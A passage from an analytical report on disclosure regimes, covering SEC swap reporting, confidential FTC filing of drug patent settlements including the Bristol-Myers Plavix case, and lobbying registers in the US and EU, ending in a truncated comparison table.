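The SEC did much less about swaps. It had proposed treating holders of some cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares, but the proposal left out swaps like TCI's. It dropped the idea in 2023 and instead explained when such an investor might already count as an owner, for example if the investor has power over how the bank votes. Cash-settled swaps generally do not make an investor an owner, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting* notes. Investors who have to file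 a Schedule 13D must list such contracts on it, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*.

A fund with 5.1% of a company's shares and swaps on another 10% has to report both, but a fund with 4.9% and the same swaps generally reports neither, as long as it has no understanding with its swap counterparty, a bank, about the company shares the bank holds. The SEC has known about this displacement at least since the CSX case.

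Since 2025 the SEC has mostly tried to reduce what companies must disclose. In February 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation (Jones Day, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, 2026). In May the SEC proposed letting companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), Atkins said companies would remain free to decide how often to announce earnings. But under the proposal, readers might have to wait longer for the text of contracts, because a company that announces a contract on Form 8-K can attach the text to its next periodic report.

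Later that month the SEC published two more proposals, which would restructure much of the reporting system for listed companies, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026). By contrast, since March 2026 a new law has required directors and officers of foreign companies listed in the United States to report their holdings and trades.

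### The case for secrecy and delay

Activist investors argue that they need time before disclosing a stake. TCI spent money studying railroads and took the risk that CSX would ignore it. If other investors could see each purchase immediately, they would bid up the price and share the gains without doing the work. Fewer funds would then look for badly run companies. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites studies in which companies became more productive and innovative after activists bought in, which presumably benefited their other shareholders.

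The objection to the delay is that it costs investors who sell before the filing. Suppose a pensioner sells 1,000 shares at $40 two days before a filing that lifts the price to $42. The pensioner misses out on $2,000, and the fund may well be the buyer. Perhaps the price would never have risen without the fund, so a short delay is a defensible reward for its research. That argument doesn't justify tipping off friends, who have done no research, or company insiders buying before an 8-K appears.

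The length of the delay also matters. Congress originally allowed ten days, and the SEC now allows about a week. TCI used swaps to extend the delay to most of a year, although no one had decided that activists needed that long.

Companies also have a good argument for hiding some contract terms. If a drug maker had to publish the price it pays for an ingredient, its other suppliers would know how much they could charge. The study of short selling suggests that many redactions are made for legitimate reasons like this. But investors can't tell which ones are, because they see only a blank space. Someone has to read the redacted text, though it need not be a competitor. Before 2019, the SEC's staff did this in confidence, much as competition regulators do when drug companies settle patent disputes.

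## Drug patent settlements: confidential filing with regulators

Since January 2004, American drug companies have had to send the full text of certain patent settlements to two competition agencies, which keep them confidential. The requirement is meant to catch deals in which a brand-name drug maker pays a rival to keep a cheaper version off the market. Large open payments almost disappeared from the filings only after the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that they could break the law. In the best-known violation, over the blood thinner Plavix, the agencies learned of an unfiled promise because the company that had received it told them.

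### Paying a rival to wait

A generic is a copy of a brand-name drug, usually sold at a much lower price. A company can apply to sell one before the brand's patent expires by arguing that the patent is invalid or that the generic doesn't infringe it. The brand company often sues, and the two may settle before a court decides.

Suppose a drug earns its maker 100 a year. If the generic company wins the lawsuit, the brand will earn 30, the generic will earn 20, and patients and insurers will save the other 50. Both companies think the generic has an even chance of winning, so on average they expect litigation to leave the brand with 65 a year and the generic with 10. The brand could instead pay the generic 20 a year to stay off the market until the patent expires, which critics call pay-for-delay. The brand would then keep 80 and the generic would get 20. Both would do better than they expect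 to in court, but patients and insurers would lose an average of 25 a year in savings.

The companies could also settle without a payment. If they agree that the generic can enter halfway through the patent's remaining life, each company earns what it would have earned on average from the lawsuit, and buyers keep their 25. Regulators therefore look for payments rather than objecting to every settlement that delays a generic.

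The payment can be a promise by the brand company not to sell its own drug as a generic (an "authorized generic"), instead of cash. The first company to challenge a patent can win 180 days as the only generic seller, but the brand company may still launch an authorized generic during that time. If the first challenger would earn 60 over those six months without that competition but 30 with it, the promise is worth 30 to the challenger.

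### What the companies must file

Congress created the filing duty in the *Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act* of 2003. Both companies must send the settlement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department within ten business days of signing, and before the generic goes on sale. They must include any related agreement between them and, since October 2018, any other agreement they made within 30 days of the settlement. If they agreed on something without writing it down, each must file a description that discloses "all the terms and conditions".

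The Act therefore covers the usual ways of hiding a side agreement, including a second contract and a spoken promise. If a whole settlement goes unfiled, that should be fairly easy to notice because the lawsuit it ended is on a public court docket, but a spoken promise leaves no such record.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $18,768 a day, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The maximum was previously $11,000, and it did not rise this year because of OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A court can also order the company to comply.

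The agencies cannot publish what they receive, except as needed in a legal proceeding, though Congress may see it. Filing a settlement creates no presumption that it is illegal, nor does the settlement become legal if the agencies don't respond.

### The promise Bristol-Myers did not file

US sales of Plavix exceeded $3.5 billion in 2006. Bristol-Myers Squibb sold the drug in partnership with the French company Sanofi, under a patent that ran until November 2011. Apotex, a Canadian generic maker, challenged the patent in 2001, and the partners sued in 2002.

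The FTC had previously accused Bristol-Myers of agreeing in 1994 to pay another generic maker $72.5 million to drop a patent challenge, according to the agency's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2009). In 2003 the company accepted an order that barred it from giving a generic company anything of value for staying off the market, unless the FTC first advised that the settlement raised no antitrust problem.

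The Department of Justice's *Information*, which sets out the charges against Bristol-Myers, describes a settlement the company signed with Apotex in March 2006. The settlement let Apotex sell its generic from September 2011, two months before the patent expired. Bristol-Myers promised not to launch an authorized generic for the first six months, as Apotex had insisted. It also promised Apotex $60 million if regulators rejected the deal by the end of June, and compensation if Plavix sales fell too low before Apotex entered the market. The FTC objected to all three promises and let the company withdraw the settlement and renegotiate.

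Andrew Bodnar, a senior vice president of Bristol-Myers, went alone to Apotex's offices in Toronto on 12 May. The two sides discussed the fact that the FTC would not approve a written promise about an authorized generic. Bodnar then assured Apotex orally that Bristol-Myers would not launch one. The FTC's review had kept the promise out of the written contract, as intended, but had not stopped Bodnar from making it orally.

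Bristol-Myers filed the revised settlement on 30 May without mentioning the oral promise. Apotex filed on 5 June and attached a letter reporting the promise. Both companies met the ten-day deadline.

The FTC asked Bristol-Myers to certify that it had made no promises outside the written text, including any about an authorized generic. Bodnar signed the certificate on 12 June. In July Apotex repeated its account in a sworn declaration. The FTC opened an investigation to find out which company was lying. Eight days later, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

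The settlement had collapsed by then. It also needed approval from state attorneys general, who had refused, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bristol-Myers pleads guilty in Plavix case* reports. Apotex began selling its generic on 8 August, and a court halted the sales on 31 August.

### Pleas and penalties

In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007), Bristol-Myers agreed to plead guilty to two counts of making false statements, one for the incomplete filing and one for the certificate. According to *Bristol-Myers Squibb to Pay $1 Million Fine to Resolve Antitrust Investigation* (2007), the company admitted that Bodnar had given assurances but denied that they amounted to a "side agreement". This distinction did not change the outcome, and a filing duty that depended on it would be easy to avoid.

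Bodnar first faced a charge that carried up to five years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Bristol-Myers Squibb Senior Vice President Indicted for Lying* (2008). He later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence charged in the department's *Information* (2009), knowingly signing a false certificate. The judge also ordered him to write a book about the case, Courthouse News reports. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb settles FTC Plavix probe* is the source for the states' settlement in the table.

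| Who paid | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers | Guilty plea, June 2007 | $1 million |
| Bristol-Myers | Settlement with the states, December 2008 | $1.1 million |
| Bristol-Myers | Settlement with the FTC, March 2009 | $2.1 million |
| Bodnar | Guilty plea, April 2009 | $5,000 and two years' probation |

The FTC's case was the first under the 2003 filing duty. The FTC called $2.1 million the largest fine the law allowed, counting the 94 days from the filing on 30 May to the court's order on 31 August. At $11,000 a day under the Act and another $11,000 a day under the 2003 order, that comes to about $2.07 million. A company without an earlier order against it would have owed half as much.

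The company's penalties totaled $4.2 million, less than half a day's American sales of Plavix. Even at today's rate, the Act's fines for a full year of concealment would be at most $6.9 million. If Bristol-Myers had weighed only the fines, F in the filing condition (D < pF + E), it would have had little reason to disclose the promise. Criminal charges matter more to the executive who has to sign, and Bodnar's conviction rested on the certificate. The yearly confirmation that GAO proposed for executive agreements would be a milder version of this signing requirement.

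### Why Apotex told the FTC

Apotex had its own duty to describe oral terms and faced a fine if it didn't. It may also have wanted a record of a promise it could hardly have enforced in court five years later. It may have cared less than Bristol-Myers about saving the settlement, since it was able to start selling its generic within weeks.

Requiring both drug companies to file made the disclosure more likely, because each had to consider what the other would send. If Apotex reported the promise, Bristol-Myers would gain nothing by hiding it and would risk prosecution. The United Nations needs only one party to file a treaty, so it often has no second account to check against the first.

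The method fails if both companies keep quiet. The FTC would then have received two matching texts that looked complete. Outsiders might have suspected something in 2011, when Bristol-Myers did not launch an authorized generic, but a company can have innocent reasons for that. Two companies that settle many patent disputes with each other would have more to lose by informing than Apotex did.

Apotex did not profit from informing the FTC either. It later sought $3.4 billion from Bristol-Myers, claiming that the false certificate had wrecked the settlement, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol Pleads Guilty To Criminal Charges To Settle DoJ Investigation Over Plavix*. Apotex itself eventually had to pay Bristol-Myers and Sanofi $444 million, as Fierce Pharma's *Ex-BMS exec finishes book, and sentence, in conviction* reports. The payment was for selling its generic in August 2006, not for telling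 the FTC, but the outcome would not encourage another company in its position to inform.

In 2011 FTC staff found that Sanofi-Aventis, Watson and Synthon had not reported agreements as the law required, but the FTC took no enforcement action and urged the industry to study its advice.

### Payments before and after Actavis

The FTC's newest report, *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*, gives yearly totals since filing became mandatory. Fiscal years run from October to September. The third column counts settlements that both delayed the generic drug and openly paid its maker. The last column excludes those in which the only payment was less than $7 million towards the generic company's legal costs.

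| Fiscal year | Final settlements | Delay and payment | Without small legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2007 | 33 | 14 | 14 |
| 2008 | 66 | 16 | 15 |
| 2009 | 68 | 19 | 11 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2011 | 156 | 28 | 25 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2015 | 170 | 14 | 5 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
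| 2017 | 226 | 20 | 3 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2019 | 194 | 24 | 3 |
| 2020 | 205 | 20 | 1 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

From 2004 to 2012, companies filed 131 settlements with payments of the more suspicious kind, about 21% of the total. These filings gave the FTC written proof of payments it considered harmful, but the legal risk was limited because a federal appeals court had overturned the agency's ruling against one such settlement in 2005. Other courts also tended to allow payments that didn't delay the generic past the patent's expiry.

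In June 2013 the Supreme Court held in FTC v. Actavis that a payment could violate antitrust law even if the patent was still in force, and that courts should weigh each settlement's effect on competition against its justifications. From 2014 to 2021 only 26 of 1,631 settlements, or 1.6%, had payments of the more suspicious kind. Such settlements began to decline in fiscal 2013, most of which came before the ruling. Companies may have been responding to the news that the Court had taken the case.

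The threat of liability probably explains the drop, since the filing duty was in force throughout and cannot explain it by itself. But filing likely made that threat more credible, because the FTC did not have to discover the settlements before challenging them. Nobody can separate the two effects completely, because companies had to file throughout the period when payments were risky.

Liability also increased D, what a company stands to lose by filing. D was small while the payments seemed legal, but once companies could be held liable, filing an unlawful payment gave the regulator evidence against them. The drug maker Cephalon paid $1.2 billion over a settlement that delayed generic versions of Provigil, according to *FTC oversight of pharmaceutical sector* (2024). That is more than 500 times what Bristol-Myers paid the FTC for hiding a promise. A company that still wants to pay a rival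 therefore has a strong reason to leave the payment out of the filing or disguise it.

### From cash to quantity limits

All 33 open payments in fiscal 2021 were for legal fees and averaged about $3.1 million. The FTC considers small payments of this kind unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because a company that settles saves the cost of a trial. Some generic companies may have received more than they spent on legal fees, but this can't be detected from the averages.

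Since fiscal 2013 the agency has separately counted "possible compensation", meaning terms that might be worth money to the generic company depending on the market. One example is a royalty that falls if the brand company launches an authorized generic. Suppose a generic company with $100 million in sales owes the brand company a 20% royalty, which drops to zero if an authorized generic is launched. Launching one would cost the brand company $20 million in royalties, so the clause discourages a launch even if the brand company hasn't promised to hold off.

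Settlements increasingly limit how much the generic company may sell. A generic company that can sell freely cuts its price to win customers. If it may supply only 5% of the market, it can sell its whole allowance slightly below the brand's price and has no reason to go lower. Both companies then profit from high prices. FTC staff found such limits in 23 settlements, covering eight drugs, between fiscal 2018 and 2021, including 11 settlements in fiscal 2021.

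A looser limit may do little harm, but FTC's *MMA Reports* (2020) explains that staff need facts beyond the agreement itself to judge its effect. Courts are also considering forms of payment other than cash. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026) let hospitals and insurers continue a lawsuit over settlements involving a cancer drug, and accepted that higher prices per unit could count as payment. The court had to assume that the buyers' allegations were true, so it has not found that anyone broke the law.

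Companies appear to have replaced some, but not all, of the suspicious payments with these terms. In fiscal 2021, 17 settlements had possible compensation. Even if all 17 were disguised payments, that would be about half the 33 suspicious payments of 2012, although there were more settlements overall in 2021. The comparison understates the fall if some 2012 settlements had disguised terms that nobody counted. But neither year's figures would include oral promises like Bodnar's unless one side reported them.

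### What is gained and lost when only the regulator reads

Because the filings are confidential, the law can require the full text of each settlement. A listed company can redact a price from a contract it files publicly with the SEC, but a drug company has no comparable reason to withhold one from the FTC. Confidentiality also keeps the terms from competitors. If every generic maker could see what the brand had offered the others, each might hold out for the same payment, and companies could use the filings to coordinate when they enter the market. Publishing concrete prices in Denmark did harm because sellers followed them most closely.

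The FTC also has the staff and powers to act on the filings it receives. Unlike the congressional committees that received executive agreements, it classifies every settlement, can demand more information and can sue. It won a case against the generic maker Impax over a settlement that combined a large payment with a promise not to launch an authorized generic.

Hidden payments in the settlements harm the patients, hospitals and insurers who pay for the drugs, but they cannot see the settlements or check whether the FTC overlooked something. The FTC's reports give totals without naming the companies, and they come late. In January 2025 staff published four years of reports at once, the newest covering a period that ended in September 2021.

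Confidentiality weakens protection even for generic companies. In fiscal 2021, 167 settlements let the generic company enter after a wait but before the patent expired, and all but one of these allowed earlier entry if certain events occurred. One common event is the brand company giving another generic company an earlier date. This term resembles buyer B's promise that no competitor would pay less, and it has the same weakness, because the generic company can't read its rivals' settlements. It will notice when a rival's product reaches pharmacies, but by then it may have missed its own chance to enter earlier.

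A short public notice for each settlement could help buyers see which settlements to question. It could name the drug, the companies and the generic's entry date, and state whether the generic company received anything of value, while keeping prices and quantities confidential. Publishing entry dates might help rivals coordinate, but companies already disclose some of those dates.

A bill before the Senate, S. 1096, would change the liability rules by presuming a settlement unlawful if the generic company receives anything of value and agrees to delay selling its drug. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Myths vs. Facts* (2026) objects that this would discourage settlements that bring generics to market early. Its example is the multiple sclerosis drug Aubagio, whose generics arrived in 2023 although some patents ran until 2034.

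The FTC's counts weaken that objection. Settlements became more common after Actavis, and in fiscal 2021, 152 of the 199 settlements delayed the generic without any explicit or possible payment. Companies can evidently settle without paying each other. But the bill would go further than Actavis, and "anything of value" could cover terms that don't harm buyers. A company unsure whether a harmless term counted would have a new reason to keep it out of the written agreement.

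## Lobbying registers in the United States and the European Union

Lobbyists in Washington must report who pays them, how much and on which issues, and prosecutors can take them to court if they don't. In Brussels, many officials must refuse to meet lobbyists who aren't on the EU's register. Both registers are limited precedents for recording commitments, since lobbyists report clients, spending and contacts but seldom any promise made in return. They are more useful for comparing legal action and refused meetings as penalties. By one estimate, about half the people paid to influence American policy in 2012 reported no lobbying. Applications to the EU register rose by about 70% in 2025, when more officials had to refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists.

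### What a Washington lobbyist files

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a lobbying firm to register with both houses of Congress for each client from which it expects to earn more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation that lobbies through its own employees must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest of the yearly audits the law requires, registrants file quarterly reports that list the client, the individual lobbyists, the issues, the houses of Congress and agencies they lobbied, and their income or spending to the nearest $10,000. Twice a year, firms and individual lobbyists also report their political contributions.

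Suppose a drug company pays a firm $50,000 a quarter to oppose a bill, and the firm's lobbyist tells a senator that the company will build a factory in the senator's state if the bill fails. The quarterly report would show the company, the $50,000, the bill and the word "Senate". It wouldn't name the senator or mention the factory. The contribution reports come closest to recording an exchange, but they list donations and not what anyone promised in return.

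### Staying under 20%

Someone paid to work for a client counts as that client's lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for the client and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they work for the client over three months. A contact is a conversation with, or message to, a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior official in the executive branch. Time spent preparing for contacts counts towards the 20%.

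Because the threshold is a share of the time spent on each client, a consultant can get below it without lobbying any less. If 25 of the 100 hours worked for a client were spent lobbying, another 26 hours of general advice would bring the share down to 19.8%. A consultant with ten clients could work 50 hours a quarter for each, spend nine of those hours lobbying, and so lobby for 90 hours in total without having to register for any client. A consultant can also leave the calls to a registered colleague and only advise on whom to call and what to say.

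*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) points out that consultants calculate for themselves what share of their time they spend lobbying, and nobody checks the figure independently. Its best-known example is Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats, who in 2004 became a policy adviser at Alston and Bird, a law firm that also lobbies. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million that year to $6.6 million in 2005. Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

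Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, received an estimated $1.65 million from the mortgage company Freddie Mac and described himself as a strategic adviser who drew on his training as a historian. According to LaPira's *Shadow lobbyists and the revolving door* (2013), his contracts stipulated that he was not lobbying. Governments do the same when they state that an agreement creates no legal obligations. Such statements prove little, but the parties can cite them if anyone asks why they didn't file.

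Some rules meant to limit lobbyists' influence have also given people a reason to avoid registering. In 2007 Congress lengthened the time that former members and senior staff must wait before lobbying, and the Obama administration later restricted the hiring of recent lobbyists. In the filing condition (D < pF + E), both changes raised D, the cost of disclosure, for anyone who moved between government and private work. Even the American League of Lobbyists removed "lobbyist" from its name.

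### Estimates of unregistered lobbying

Two political scientists, Tim LaPira and Herschel Thomas, tried to estimate how many people were missing from the register. LaPira's *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (2013) explains that they drew a random sample from a commercial directory of people who work in lobbying and advocacy, then had students look up each person's current and past jobs online. Of the people paid to influence policy, 52.3% had reported no lobbying in 2012, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. This means that for every ten people who reported lobbying, between nine and thirteen did not.

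The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not faults in the directory. Its publisher took some names from lobbying reports, which would make registered lobbyists too common in the sample. It may also have missed people who avoid publicity. Both problems would make the estimate too low. However, the researchers counted anyone paid to influence policy, including people who planned campaigns or gave advice but never contacted an official. Many of them had no duty to register, so the 52.3% is not the share of lobbyists who broke the law.

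LaPira also estimated that organisations spent $6.7 billion on influencing the federal government in 2012, about twice the amount they disclosed. That figure is based on the assumption that each unregistered person accounts for as much spending as a registered one, around $270,000 a year. If each accounted for only a quarter of that, the hidden spending would be about $0.85 billion instead of $3.4 billion. The count of people is therefore much better evidence than the dollar total.

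Among people who had worked for the federal government, 41% reported no lobbying, a lower share than among those who had not. Former congressional staff were more likely than former agency staff to report lobbying. LaPira thinks people call work on a bill lobbying, but not work on a regulation. The law's definition of a contact may also help explain the difference. It covers every employee of a member of Congress but only the upper ranks and political appointees in an agency, so someone who talks to the career official drafting a regulation may not have made a contact.

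d'Este and colleagues looked for traces of unregistered lobbying in firms' income. They identified former members of Congress and senior staff who joined lobbying firms without registering, and found that the firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20% when such a person arrived. Revenue did not rise in this way when firms hired unregistered people with no congressional experience, so extra staff alone don't explain it. The increase was about what a typical registered lobbyist brings in, which is surprising if the newcomers spent less than a fifth of their time lobbying.

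d'Este and colleagues concluded that the newcomers were either exceptionally productive or often over the threshold. A third possibility is that a famous name attracts clients even if its owner makes few calls. The study therefore shows that unregistered people can be valuable to a lobbying practice, but it can't establish that any of them broke the law.

The number of unregistered lobbyists depends heavily on the definition. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow lobbyists run rampant in the swamp*, the group that d'Este and colleagues studied was 3.8% as large as the registered workforce at the same firms. Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016) quotes the political scientist James Thurber, who estimated that around 100,000 people worked in lobbying and advocacy in Washington. LaPira's spending figures imply about 12,000 registered lobbyists, so by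 Thurber's estimate nearly nine in ten would be unregistered. But his figure was an expert's judgement and covered anyone in advocacy.

### What the yearly audit measures

For its 2026 audit, GAO drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 that lobbyists filed between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. It then interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to support what they had reported.

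| Item in the report | Share of reports with full supporting documents |
|---|---|
| Income or spending | 94% |
| Issue areas | 87% |
| Lobbied the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbied the House | 82% |
| Agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Names of lobbyists | 80% |

The margins of error are up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for agencies. A missing document doesn't prove that a report is false, since the law doesn't require lobbyists to keep records. About 22% of reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government job, which readers would need to know to spot someone lobbying former colleagues. In a separate check against campaign finance data, GAO estimated that 7% of contribution reports omitted at least one donation. Few lobbyists could attribute errors to the forms, since 85 of the 95 who answered said the quarterly reports were easy to complete.

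When a registered lobbyist misses a report, House and Senate officials send a notice. If the lobbyist hasn't responded properly within 60 days, the officials refer the case to federal prosecutors at the US Attorney's Office in Washington. The office received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016–2025, and in about 46% of them the lobbyist had filed by December 2025. Many of the remaining cases concern people who no longer lobby for the firm. At roughly 1,200 a year, referrals amount to a little over 1% of the quarterly and contribution reports filed in the audited year, so most people who register file their reports.

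The maximum penalties are $200,000 for each civil violation and five years in prison for a crime. In practice, the office sends emails and letters and makes phone calls. It has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and it reported no civil or criminal action to GAO against a lobbyist under the Act in 2025. In 2015, a lobbying firm, the Carmen Group, agreed to pay $125,000 for failing to report lobbying and contributions.

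None of these figures covers people who never registered. If the law requires 1,000 people to register and 94% of the reports filed have supporting documents, GAO will report 94% whether 500 or 900 of them registered. Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) made this criticism, and GAO states that the law doesn't require it to look for people who failed to register. Referrals also miss these people, because officials notice a missing report only if the lobbyist is already on the register.

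To find the others, an auditor would need a list from another source, such as LaPira's directory or the calendars of the officials whom lobbyists visit. American lobbyists don't have to name the officials they met, so even a senator's complete calendar would be hard to match with the reports.

### How Brussels refuses access

The European Parliament and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the Transparency Register in 2011. The Council, where national governments negotiate, joined under a new agreement in 2021. The agreement is not a law, so the institutions cannot use it to fine anyone for not registering. Instead, each institution decides which meetings and activities to close to unregistered lobbyists.

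The EU's definition of lobbying has no time threshold. It covers any activity by an organisation or self-employed person that aims to influence EU policy, laws or decisions, according to *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, a presentation by officials who run the register (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025). Companies report their yearly lobbying costs, consultancies list their clients and the revenue from each, and non-commercial groups report their budgets and funding sources. The rules exempt spontaneous encounters and answers to an official's specific request for facts. They also exempt foreign governments' authorities, unless the authorities work through an intermediary or an office without diplomatic status.

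In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU institutions, published a review of the register that concentrated on 2019–2022. It found that at the Commission, only the commissioners, their personal staff and the directors-general, who head departments, had to refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists. At the Council's secretariat, only the secretary-general and directors-general had to do so. Members of Parliament could meet anyone, although lobbyists needed to register to get a long-term pass to the building.

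The duty also applied only to arranged meetings. The Commission counted a video call as a meeting but not a one-to-one phone call, so a lobbyist could avoid the rule by phoning instead. The institutions had few controls to check that officials who were supposed to refuse unregistered lobbyists did so.

Registered lobbyists faced little risk of serious sanctions. The joint secretariat that runs the register removed an average of 990 a year, mostly after routine checks or because they hadn't updated their entries. Only six removals followed complaints and investigations, and the secretariat barred just one of those lobbyists from registering again. The auditors also found duplicate entries and missing financial data. About a third of the NGOs (1,207 of 3,529) had declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests, so they didn't have to disclose who funded them. Some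 of these declarations were probably accurate, but the auditors found no evidence that the secretariat had systematically checked the older ones.

### The Qatar scandal

In December 2022, allegations emerged that Qatar had bought influence with current and former members of the European Parliament. Noestlinger, in *EU auditors say lobbyists can easily slip under bloc's radar*, reports similar accusations against Morocco. Qatar has denied wrongdoing, and Morocco has complained of "judicial harassment".

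The auditors found that an NGO linked to the scandal had co-hosted a conference with Parliament staff on Parliament's premises in June 2022. The NGO wasn't on the register and didn't then need to be. Parliament closed this gap in July 2023 by requiring co-hosts and speakers at events on its premises to register. Another organisation implicated in the scandal was on the register. The secretariat suspended it in December 2022, and during the months when readers had most reason to look at its budget and record of meetings, both were missing from the public website, until March 2023.

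A stricter register might have kept the NGO from hosting the conference, which would have denied it some respectability, but it would have done little about the alleged payments. A politician who has taken money from a lobbyist has no reason to refuse that lobbyist a meeting, and neither of them would disclose the payment. Qatar's diplomats could also have met politicians without registering. Denying access to unregistered lobbyists, like the League of Nations' rule against unregistered treaties, depends on someone who may be a party to the secret.

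### Wider refusals since 2025

The institutions have since barred more officials from meeting unregistered lobbyists. Since 1 January 2025, commissioners, their personal staff and all Commission managers, down to heads of unit, may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish their meetings, with minutes, within two weeks. According to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*, the number of officials who must publish meetings has risen from about 400 to 1,500, and the minutes must include the main arguments and conclusions. The minutes could therefore record a promise an official makes at a meeting, although the official's own side writes them.

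In May 2025 Parliament adopted a similar rule for its managers. Its elected members may still meet unregistered lobbyists, but since November 2023 all members have had to publish their scheduled meetings.

These changes went further than the auditors' advice that directors and more senior officials should meet only registered lobbyists. But the auditors also wanted a common definition of a meeting and the publication of unscheduled meetings. The 2021 agreement was due for review by July 2025, and a Council working party concluded that June that it didn't need revising, according to the Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025).

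Lobbyists responded quickly to the new rules. In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counted 4,112 new registrations in 2025 and a total of 17,269 by April 2026. Kergueno attributes the growth largely to the new access rules and contrasts it with the hundreds who joined in most earlier years. That contrast looks exaggerated, since the secretariat checked 3,536 new applications in 2024. But by mid-November 2025 the secretariat had checked more than 6,000 that year, about 70% more than in all of 2024, and the timing suggests that the new rules caused much of the increase.

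The secretariat had less time to check existing entries. It checked 4,441 in 2024 but just over 1,800 in 2025 up to mid-November. At that rate, it would need about eight years to check the whole register, while the auditors had recommended three. The access rules brought more organisations onto the register, but readers may have less reason to trust what those organisations report.

The published meetings also provide the second list that American auditors lack. Kergueno counted 27,523 meetings logged by Commission officials between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the whole previous five-year term. A reader can compare these with the register and ask why an organisation that reports very low lobbying costs had fifty meetings. The comparison is harder for Parliament, because only slightly more than half of its members record lobbyists under their registered names.

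### Prosecutors or a closed door

Suppose registration would cost a company $2,000 in paperwork and unwelcome attention, and the company estimates a one in 200 chance of paying the maximum American fine of $200,000. The expected penalty, pF in the filing condition, is $1,000, so the company does not register. Suppose instead that the company needs a meeting worth $50,000 to it, and the official will refuse to see it unless it registers. Then E is $50,000, and the company registers. But if a phone call would work almost as well, so that losing the meeting would cost only $1,000, the company calls instead of registering.

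Refusing to meet unregistered lobbyists works best when the official is honest and the lobbyist has no other way to gain access. The official can look up a visitor before accepting a meeting, much as a browser checks that a website's certificate comes with a log's receipt. Nobody has to prove how a consultant spent the past three months, and the penalty applies before any lobbying takes place. The register's growth in 2025 suggests that refusal does persuade organisations to sign up, an effect that critics underrate. The website of Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, states that the register has no effective sanctions. That is a fair complaint about false entries, since an inaccurate registration gives the same access as an accurate one.

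The rule can also shut out people with something useful to say, such as a small charity that has never dealt with the EU institutions. The harm is usually modest, because the charity can register and ask again, and an official who needs a specific fact can request it without waiting.

Prosecutors can act even when an official would rather not refuse an unregistered lobbyist. They can demand emails and bank records, question both sides and punish a lie years later, while a head of unit in Brussels can't do any of this. But prosecutors have other priorities, and they first need to hear about the offence. The 20% threshold also gives a lobbyist plenty of room to argue that registration wasn't required. Punishment for unregistered lobbying is so rare in the United States that the threat can't influence a careful adviser much.

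Enforcement can also weaken without any change in the law. A separate American statute requires people who do political work for foreign governments and other foreign clients to register with the Justice Department. In a memorandum of 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under that statute only for conduct similar to traditional espionage by foreign governments, and told the unit in charge to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance.

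A government can combine these penalties. Ireland can fine or imprison people who break its lobbying rules, and Germany can fine people for failing to register, or for registering late or inaccurately, by up to €50,000 if the violation was intentional. The EU could keep denying access to unregistered lobbyists and add fines for false entries, but it would need a law to impose them.

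## How far the registers deterred hidden commitments

None of the eight systems ended hidden commitments, and there is good evidence for only one that a particular kind became rarer. American drug companies filed 33 settlements with suspicious payments in fiscal 2012 and none in fiscal 2021, mainly because a court ruling had made such payments risky. The register of secured loans probably deters secret liens too, since a lender that hides its claim may lose it. For treaties, company contracts and lobbying, nobody knows whether the register reduced secret dealing or only changed its form.

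The table gives American and European lobbying separate rows and omits the fare database that the airlines ran themselves.

| System | Coverage | Deadline | Sanction | Who checks | Best compliance figure | Best-known evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Every treaty or engagement | At once | Not binding until registered | Nobody | None | German-Soviet protocol, 1939 |
| United Nations | Every treaty and international agreement | As soon as possible | Parties can't invoke it before UN bodies | Secretariat, from the filed text | 44% of 126 claims settlements, 1945–1971 | US assurance on missiles in Turkey, 1962 (probably not covered) |
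| US executive agreements | Binding agreements; since 2023, significant non-binding ones | The month after signature | Usually none | Two committees and GAO | 71% of reported items on time, 2023–2025 | Calling a promise non-binding |
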